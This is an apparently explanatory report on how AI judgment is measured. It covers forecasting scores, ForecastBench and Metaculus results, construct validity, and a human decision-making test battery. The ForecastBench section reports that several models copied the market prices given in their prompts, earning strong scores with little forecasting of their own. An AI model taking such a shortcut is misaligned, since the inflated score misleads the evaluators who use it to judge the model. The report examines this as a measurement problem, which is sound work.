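# Measuring AI judgment beyond calibration and forecast accuracy

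## What judgment means and how a test of it is checked

Judgment is the ability to form beliefs and choose actions well when nobody can look up or calculate the answer. A doctor uses it to decide whether a vague symptom needs a scan, and a manager to decide how far to trust a supplier's promise. Psychologists have long tested judgment in people, and researchers now also test it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one common method, forecasting, researchers ask a model for the probabilities of future events and later compare its answers with what happened.

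Forecasting has an advantage over most other tests of judgment because every question eventually gets a definite answer. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that most fields have no clear ground truth for whether a judgment was good.

AI systems now do well on this kind of test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people who finish in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Even so, the result raises the question of whether a model could forecast as well as the best people and still judge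 badly, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on its decisions.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The most common forecasting score comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no event, the scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that number from the stated probability, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the forecasts:

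Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain of the wrong answer every time scores 1. Brier's original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubled the scores and made the scale run from 0 to 2. Ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who gave a 30% chance each time would have scored 0.42.

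Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Squaring the errors achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The choice of f affects only the second term, which is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

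Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. Two calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy. Suppose eight of ten events happen, and Alice gives every event an 80% chance. She is calibrated, and her Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 100% to the eight events that happen and 0% to the two that do not. He is also calibrated, but his Brier score is 0, the best possible.

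Ben knows which events will happen, while Alice knows only how many. Ben therefore has discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not, and Alice lacks it. Another forecaster, Cara, says 60% for the eight events that happen and 40% for the two that do not. She separates the events as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are far too cautious. Each of her errors is 0.4, so her Brier score is 0.16, the same as Alice's.

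Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way to take such scores apart:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other two terms require grouping events by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight groups by size.

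| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 100% for the eight, 0% for the two | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Cara | 60% for the eight, 40% for the two | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Alice and Cara tie, but Cara is the better adviser, at least if her record is more than luck. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can always repair calibration afterwards but cannot supply discrimination. Someone who knows Cara's record can read her 60% as "yes" and her 40% as "no", but no such adjustment to Alice's forecasts will identify the two events that don't happen.

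Two forecasters can have the same Brier score and still differ greatly. The score also doesn't measure how useful their forecasts are. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own belief, how well it matches the weather, and how much it benefits people who act on it. The Brier score measures the second of these. An accurate frost warning is very useful to a fruit grower who can cover the trees but of little use to one who cannot.

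### Correspondence and coherence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond identified two standards in research on judgment, correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is agreement with the facts. Coherence is agreement with the rules of logic and probability, or with some other formal model, as Dunwoody (2009) puts it in *Introduction to the special issue*. Suppose someone thinks it more likely that a minister will resign and the government will then fall than that the minister will resign at all. That belief breaks a rule of probability, and we can tell this before we know what happens. But coherence does not guarantee truth. A forecast that gives a 95% chance of snow in Cairo tomorrow and a 5% chance of no snow is absurd, even though the probabilities add up to 100%.

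The evidence is mixed on whether people who forecast accurately also think coherently. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier work and found that most studies of both standards reported only weak connections between them. It also described experiments in which people did a set of coherence tasks before forecasting. In some cases, giving more weight to the forecasts of the more coherent people improved the combined forecast by more than 30% over a simple average. Coherence is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but not enough for a score on one to replace a test of the other.

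Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, complains that later writers use both "coherence" and "correspondence" too broadly, so that "correspondence" sometimes covers speed, saving effort or success in dealing with others. He would rather ask whether people follow the right rules and reach their goals. The complaint is fair, but keeping to Hammond's narrow meanings avoids most of the confusion.

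Polonioli's discussion also shows that the narrow meaning has a limit that matters for testing models. Preferences, unlike beliefs, cannot be shown to be false by facts, so accuracy covers only part of judgment as defined above. To assess a choice, a tester has to look at whether it is consistent with other choices, or at how well it serves its goal.

### Framing resistance, perspective-taking and deferral

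Three parts of judgment seem especially likely to escape a forecasting score.

Framing resistance means making the same choice regardless of how the same facts are worded. A shopper who buys mince labelled "80% lean" but refuses the same mince labelled "20% fat" lacks it. Mellers and colleagues list framing effects among the violations of coherence, and cite studies that found them in physicians and intelligence professionals. A forecasting test that words each question only one way can give the same score to a model whose answer would move twenty points under another wording and a model whose answer wouldn't change.

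Perspective-taking means working out what other people know, want or would think, and using it in a decision. A resident giving a visitor directions does this by not saying "turn left where the bakery used to be". Forecasting uses this skill to some degree, because many questions depend on what voters or governments will do. But a forecaster can often answer such questions from past frequencies alone, such as how often sitting presidents win a second term. The same forecast gets the same Brier score either way.

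Deferral means declining to decide and passing the matter to a person or a better-placed system. A pharmacist who cannot read the dose on a prescription should phone the doctor, but one who phones about every prescription is judging badly. Calibration helps the pharmacist estimate how likely a misreading is, but the decision also depends on the harm a wrong dose would cause, the time the call would take and the chance that the doctor can settle the matter. The Brier formula requires a probability for every event, so it cannot score the answer "ask someone else".

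### Construct validity

Writing test questions for any of these abilities is much easier than showing that the questions measure the ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which covers qualities, such as anxiety, for which no single outside measure is definitive. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating "this test measures anxiety" like any other scientific claim. Researchers work out what else should be true if the claim is right, and then check whether it is.

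They gave a worked example. Scores on an imaginary test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. So the researcher collects more evidence. The scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the students' thinking. They show almost no relationship to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together, these results make anxiety a much more credible explanation than ambition, though no single result proves it.

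One kind of evidence for a test is its reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result across items, versions or occasions. Reliability is necessary but proves little, because a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is still reliable. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a quality, and validity as agreement between two very different ways.

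A test's scores depend on its form as well as its content. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another. The ratings for courtesy and honesty, two different traits, correlated .74, while the ratings for courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait. Two multiple-choice tests of judgment could likewise agree because they share a format rather than because they both measure judgment.

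Scores on a test should also not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. An early test of social intelligence failed this check. Scores on the part that asked people to recognise mental states, a skill close to perspective-taking, correlated .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test but only .23 and .31 with two other parts of the social intelligence test. The data gave no reason to think the test measured a separate social ability.

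Most users of a test want to know whether its score predicts a criterion, meaning an outcome outside the test, such as the quality of someone's work. Good criteria are hard to find, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. Expert ratings can have this problem. Karvetski and colleagues found that human raters' quality scores for forecasters' written explanations correlated .62 with a simple measure of length (the square root of the word count), although length had essentially no relationship to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Forecasters with higher average ratings did tend to be more accurate (.40), but a researcher who used such ratings to check a new test of judgment might end up rewarding long answers.

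A test also needs incremental validity, which means it must improve on the predictions that cheaper or existing measures provide. If a framing test predicts which models will do good work only because capable models do well on everything, a general ability score would work just as well.

These checks rarely combine into one number, but Cronbach and Meehl showed how to set rough limits on the share of variation in test scores that reflects the quality being tested. Suppose "creativity" means something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. Squaring .40 gives .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. The true share then lies somewhere in the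 wide range from 36% to 84%.

A score alone cannot show what a test measured, because different abilities can produce the same score. Cronbach and Meehl described empathy tests that asked a judge to watch someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general. A judge who assumed that everybody gives the typical answer could do well without any insight into the person being watched. A language model might pass a perspective-taking test the same way, because it has learned from an enormous record of what people typically say.

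Coaching is also an acute problem when testing models. If coaching raises test scores but leaves performance elsewhere unchanged, the test is a poor measure of the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that reusing existing test material makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. A researcher who borrows a published human test, such as Adult Decision-Making Competence (a set of decision tasks validated on adults in 2007), takes on this risk. The researcher must also show measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the underlying quality in models as they do in people. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so evidence from human test-takers cannot settle whether the same inferences hold for models.

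Developers of AI tests often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

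## ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments: judgment scored by forecasts

Two projects regularly compare AI forecasts with those of skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the parity result described above, and the forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, which it calls bots. In both, forecasters estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. The projects differ mainly in the human forecasts they use for comparison. ForecastBench uses forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024, while Metaculus has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season.

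### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions nobody can answer yet, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The institute now issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates by fitting public data into templates. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the past year.

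Entrants to the main "tournament" leaderboard may use any tools, including web search and combinations of several models. For each market question, they also receive the market's forecast, or price, from about ten days before their own forecasts are due. A separate "baseline" leaderboard tests models without tools or prices. Software updates the scores every night as events happen, and new entrants join the leaderboard after 50 days.

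ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, because entrants answer different questions and a plain average would be unfair to those with harder ones. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the market price is 70%, a model's forecast is 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09 and the model's is 0.04, so the model's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the model was more accurate than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together.

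The last step converts the result into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed because squared probabilities mean little to most readers:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster scores 100% on the index, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives a 51% chance to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time but scores only 51%.

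The square root also weakens the incentive to be honest. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would get the best expected Brier Index by saying 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected their article after readers pointed this out. The problem nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The problem also doesn't affect the rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them.

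In *The Copier Line*, an outside reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) shows how the human baseline is calculated. The baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Subtracting the market's Brier score on these questions (0.1003) from theirs (0.0830) gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which converts to a Brier Index of 75.6%. Those 57 questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, and 521 dataset forecasts count for the other half.

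The average difficulty changes as more questions resolve, so index values are comparable only if they are from the same date. For example, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

### The parity result of July 2026

Bastani and colleagues compared superforecasters with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the best systems' performance from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. Its score therefore reflects the whole system as well as the models.

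The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Chance could plausibly explain each of these gaps, but that does not prove the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance, and warned that they could shift as more questions resolve.

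AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute gave the July result more weight because market questions often concern one-off events, while dataset questions are easier for a forecaster who looks up past figures, a task that suits language models. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

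### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of an ageing human baseline. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, with a $50,000 prize fund. Some questions were yes-or-no and others were multiple-choice or asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

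Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, so that lucky results on the questions both groups answered would not influence the choice. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the teams' accuracy. A score of 0 means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals were better.

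| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its p-value was 0.935, so the professionals' tiny lead is no evidence that they were better. The improvement since spring could also be due to chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is much clearer. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives 95% confidence intervals of −28.63 to −11.41 for the second quarter of 2025 and −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026.

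Individual professionals still did well. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Metaculus treats these rankings as weaker evidence than the team comparison, because luck is more likely to give someone the wrong rank when many individuals compete. The choice of bots also strongly affects the team score. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

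The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, shows a similar gap between specialised and simpler systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that a bot was leading and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own, simpler bot came 33rd among the 54 people and bots that answered most of the questions in the spring Cup.

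According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most builders of winning bots average several forecasts, correct the calibration afterwards and set upper and lower limits on the probabilities. A well-calibrated bot may therefore contain a badly calibrated model, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model without these steps.

### Why forecasts are a good test

With any published test, developers can train a model on the answers, by accident or on purpose. Forecasting avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers when the model responds. The scoring also needs no human raters, who may favour long explanations over good ones. The questions cover an unusually wide range of subjects. Metaculus's spring tournament included elections, health, law, space and sport, so expertise in one field would not have been enough.

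Bastani and colleagues argue that accurate forecasting requires a model to gather data, reason about causes, think in probabilities and combine what it finds. This is plausible, because a model that regularly trusted bad sources or ignored how often similar events had happened would struggle to keep a good score over hundreds of questions. But the argument doesn't hold when there is an easier way to get a good score, as there is on ForecastBench's market questions.

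### The dispute over copied market prices

Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. Prediction markets are accurate, so copying their prices produces good scores without much forecasting.

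Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, made this one of its main objections to the benchmark. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* suggested in April 2026 that other entrants had probably found the same shortcut. In July, its *Not So Fast* criticized the parity announcement for not mentioning copying. It also described a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices.

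Dominus calculated that in August 2026, an entrant that submitted the supplied market price unchanged would have had a Brier Index of 70.9% on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. Cassi's system scored 76.6% and the superforecasters 75.6%. Even copying the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3%. Pure copying therefore doesn't explain Cassi's score, though its system may still have started from market prices and adjusted them.

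It is less certain that anyone has beaten the market. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price in uncorrected tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends these tests by arguing that other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That defence is weak for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for leading the same leaderboard.

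The superforecasters also had the prices on all 90 of their market questions, and some referred to them in their explanations. Using a price is fair, and it may be good judgment to trust a better-informed source. The institute's own baseline models give some evidence of how well models do this. Their median market score was 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%, so on the whole their changes to it made their forecasts worse.

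Good Judgment's other main objection is to the human baseline, because the superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. Good Judgment also objects to the extrapolation to current models. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute had to compare the two indirectly, through intermediate models.

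The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the extrapolation and plans a new round that would replace the old forecasts. A reader commenting on its earlier article raised the opposite concern, that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This concern is weaker now that the leading AI systems combine several models.

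The best answer to Good Judgment comes from Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads there as support for its view. The spring and summer 2026 results, published later, no longer support it. These results make it much harder to dismiss near-parity as an effect of old human data, but they don't show how the bots reach their forecasts, since bots with web search may still find prices on other sites.

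### Harder questions

Parity on these benchmarks applies only to certain kinds of question. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment notes that most of its clients need probabilities across several outcomes or a range of numbers. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, differ little from dataset questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly criticizes the relevance of some questions, citing those about chess ratings on ForecastBench and podcast rankings on Metaculus.

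Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions and asks how far this success extends. One harder type is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are closer to real decisions, which require comparing what would happen under each option. They are also harder to score, since the condition may never come true. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year before Alexander wrote, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and a new benchmark was due within months.

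Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. For example, if a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election, Democratic victories will predict a bad economy without causing it. To test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result changes, which they can't do with an election.

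Alexander's third example is progress in AI itself, which leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then did. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander describes a pattern of misses in the same direction.

### Calibration faults in general models

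Most people use a general model rather than a specialised forecasting system. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five general models on KalshiBench, 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency ranged from 12 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

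The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably far too high. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those figures were its confidence in "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time, because only 40% of the events happened. Its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time.

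On that reading, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and 65% accurate, a gap of about 15 points. It was still seriously overconfident, and was wrong 28% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. The same misreading undermines Nel's finding that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a forecaster who always said 40%. Claude used the whole scale and appears to have followed the instructions. It was also overconfident at high probabilities, since only 14 of the 20 events it gave at least a 90% chance happened.

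A model can also give inconsistent answers about the same event. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations in two ways, for example the probability that a student passes an exam and the probability that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%, and they did when the description stated the odds. When the models had to estimate the odds, the average total was between 104% and 117% for 14 of them, about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

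Cho and Koshiyama's measure cannot support their description of the 14 models as optimistic and the other two as pessimistic. The measure amounts to adding a model's probabilities for success and failure and subtracting 100. A model therefore scores +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse. The experiment does show a lack of framing resistance, since a model's forecast can depend on whether the question is about success or failure.

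The training that turns models into chatbots appears to affect the fault. Cho and Koshiyama compared the same models before and after this training. The total fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. Neither change reliably brought the total closer to 100%.

### What a forecast score omits

Even more accurate and consistent forecasts would leave out much of judgment. Suppose a hospital is preparing for winter, and a model gives a 30% chance that flu admissions will pass 500 in January. A forecasting benchmark can score that probability after January.

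But somebody else chose the question, and the hospital's real problem might be how many nurses fall ill. An excellent forecast of admissions would then be of little help. Good Judgment says no benchmark measures the skill of choosing what to ask. In its own trials, AI models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had no clear way to settle the answer. It gave no figures, so this is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

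Scoring the forecast also doesn't test whether the model can decide what to do with it. The hospital has to decide whether to open another ward, and a 30% risk may justify opening one if turning patients away would do much more harm than leaving beds empty. A model could give the right probability and then recommend the wrong decision without affecting its Brier score.

The model also doesn't have to consider the people involved. Surgeons may object if the new ward means cancelled operations, and nurses may know that the staffing plan won't work. A good manager would find out what they think and decide how much weight to give it. A market price reflects other people's opinions, but it reduces them to one number, and the forecaster never has to learn what anyone wants or why they disagree.

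Finally, the model cannot defer to, say, a regional flu specialist. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and assigns a forecast of 50% to any they skip. Metaculus lets bots skip questions but ranks them by their total score. In spring 2026 one bot answered only 51 questions and came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. These rules stop entrants from answering only the questions that suit them, but they also discourage a model from deferring when it should.

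## Adult Decision-Making Competence: a validated battery for people

Adult Decision-Making Competence (A-DMC) is a set of pen-and-paper tasks that psychologists use to test a broader range of human judgment than forecasting. It takes about an hour and tests resistance to framing directly and perspective-taking in a narrow way. Its developers also checked whether people with high scores have fewer things go wrong in their lives.

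### From experiments to a test of individuals

For decades, researchers who studied decision errors mostly asked when people make them. They found, for example, that people are more reluctant to abandon a failing investment when they have spent more on it. As Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff explain in *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), these studies usually tested one principle at a time, so they couldn't show whether people who avoid one error also avoid others.

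Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this using a Pittsburgh study of how drug problems develop. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the study followed children from about age 11, some of whom had fathers with a history of substance abuse. At the age-19 visit, 110 young men completed seven tasks adapted from laboratory experiments. The study already had years of records on the men's intelligence, families and behaviour, so Parker and Fischhoff could check whether the scores were related to the things good decision-making should be related to.

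They published the test in 2005 as Youth Decision-Making Competence (Y-DMC). Young men who did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the others. Those with high overall scores had fewer behaviour problems, even after the researchers allowed for two measures of cognitive ability. But some tasks were too short to be reliable, including one with only two questions.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published the adult version in 2007, adding questions and replacing teenage topics with adult ones. They tested 360 people aged 18 to 88, whom they recruited through social-service and other community organisations in Pittsburgh. About three quarters were women, and 40% had a bachelor's degree. The same researchers describe this sample in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015).

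The tasks assess how people decide rather than how their decisions turn out. Strough, Parker and Bruine de Bruin explain that chance affects outcomes, so a good decision can end badly. Over many decisions, however, better methods should lead to better results.

### The seven tasks

Parker and Fischhoff wanted to cover four skills: judging how likely things are, judging how much they matter, combining the two, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* matches two tasks to each of the first three skills and one to the last.

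Resistance to Framing tests whether people give the same answer when the same facts are described in positive and negative terms. It consists of 14 pairs of questions, with other tasks between the two versions in each pair. In seven pairs, people rate a single thing, such as a medical treatment described as having either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure. In the other seven, they choose between two options whose results are described as gains in one version and losses in the other.

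For Resistance to Sunk Costs, people read ten scenarios in which they have already spent money or effort they cannot recover. In one, they have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. They should switch, because finishing the payments would cost $10 more than buying the new ring. They mark their preference from 1 (keep paying the old shop) to 6 (buy from the new one), and the score is the average of the ten ratings.

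Applying Decision Rules is closer to a logic puzzle. People see a table that rates five DVD players from 1 to 5 on several features, and must pick the one that fits a customer's rule, without judging whether the rule is sensible. Lisa, for example, wants the highest average rating. The prices are identical, so she should choose player E, whose ratings on the other features add up to 14, one more than player C's. The score is the percentage of ten such questions that a person gets right.

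In Consistency in Risk Perception, people estimate the probability of events such as a car accident or a burglary, first for the next year and then for the next five years. The score is the percentage of 20 comparisons between their answers that follow the rules of probability, whether or not the estimates are realistic. For example, an accident cannot be more likely within one year than within five, and death in a terrorist attack cannot be more likely than death from any cause. The chances of having an accident and of driving accident-free must add up to 100%, which is the check that Cho and Koshiyama applied to language models.

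Recognizing Social Norms covers 16 kinds of bad or inconsiderate behaviour, from drink-driving to being late. Test-takers say whether each is "sometimes OK", and later estimate how many of 100 people their own age would say so. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the percentages of test-takers who actually said so. A rank correlation compares only the order, so someone who ranks the behaviours correctly gets a perfect score of 1 even if every estimate is far too high.

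For Under/Overconfidence, people judge whether 34 statements about everyday matters, such as "Alcohol causes dehydration", are true or false. They also rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The score is 1 minus the gap between their average confidence and the proportion of answers they got right. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 70% right scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

The seventh task, Path Independence, tested whether people choose consistently between gambles whatever happened earlier. In an example from the UBC Sauder business school's catalogue entry for the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence (ADMC)*, people choose between $50 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 for heads. They then imagine that they have already flipped once and got heads, and choose again between the same options. The earlier flip doesn't affect the new choice, so a consistent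 person chooses the same way both times.

The final index leaves out Path Independence. Bavolar (2013), in *Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students*, says that it had little connection with the other tasks, and its reliability was low according to the catalogue entry. Dropping such a task is normal, but it makes the remaining tasks look more unified than the original seven.

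Researchers calculate the index by converting each of the six scores into standard deviations above or below the sample's average, then taking the mean. The index measures how a person compares with the other test-takers, so someone with an average score may still make many errors.

### Scoring one framing pair

One framing pair describes the same two programs for responding to a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. In the positive version, Program A saves 200 people, while Program B has a 33% chance of saving all 600 and a 67% chance of saving nobody. In the negative version, 400 people die under Program A, while Program B has a 33% chance that nobody dies and a 67% chance that all 600 do. People mark their preference from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B).

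Suppose Dana marks 2 in the positive version and 5 in the negative one. She leans towards the safe program when the question is about lives saved and towards the gamble when it is about deaths. The difference between her answers is 3. If her differences on the other 13 pairs add up to 11, her average difference is (3 + 11) / 14 = 1, and her score is:

Resistance to Framing = 5 − average difference = 5 − 1 = 4

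The average in 2007 was 3.72 out of 5, which means that people's answers moved by 1.28 points per pair. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 differ by 1.94 on average, so someone who answered at random would typically score about 3.06, which makes 3.72 less impressive than it may look.

The formula also scores answers for consistency, whether or not they make sense. Someone who marked 6 on every question without reading it would get a perfect score.

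### Reliability and the common factor

The developers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people who do well on one question in a task also tend to do well on the others. The table shows alpha for the 2007 sample, as Bavolar and Parker and colleagues report it, and for 214 members of the Pittsburgh drug study who took the adult test at age 30. It also shows each task's loading, which measures how strongly its scores relate to what the tasks have in common. The last column gives the correlation between scores on the youth version at 19 and the adult version at 30.

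| Task | Reliability, 2007 | Reliability, age 30 | Loading, 2007 | Correlation from 19 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to Framing | .62 | .70 | .48 | .17 |
| Resistance to Sunk Costs | .54 | .55 | .23 | .18 |
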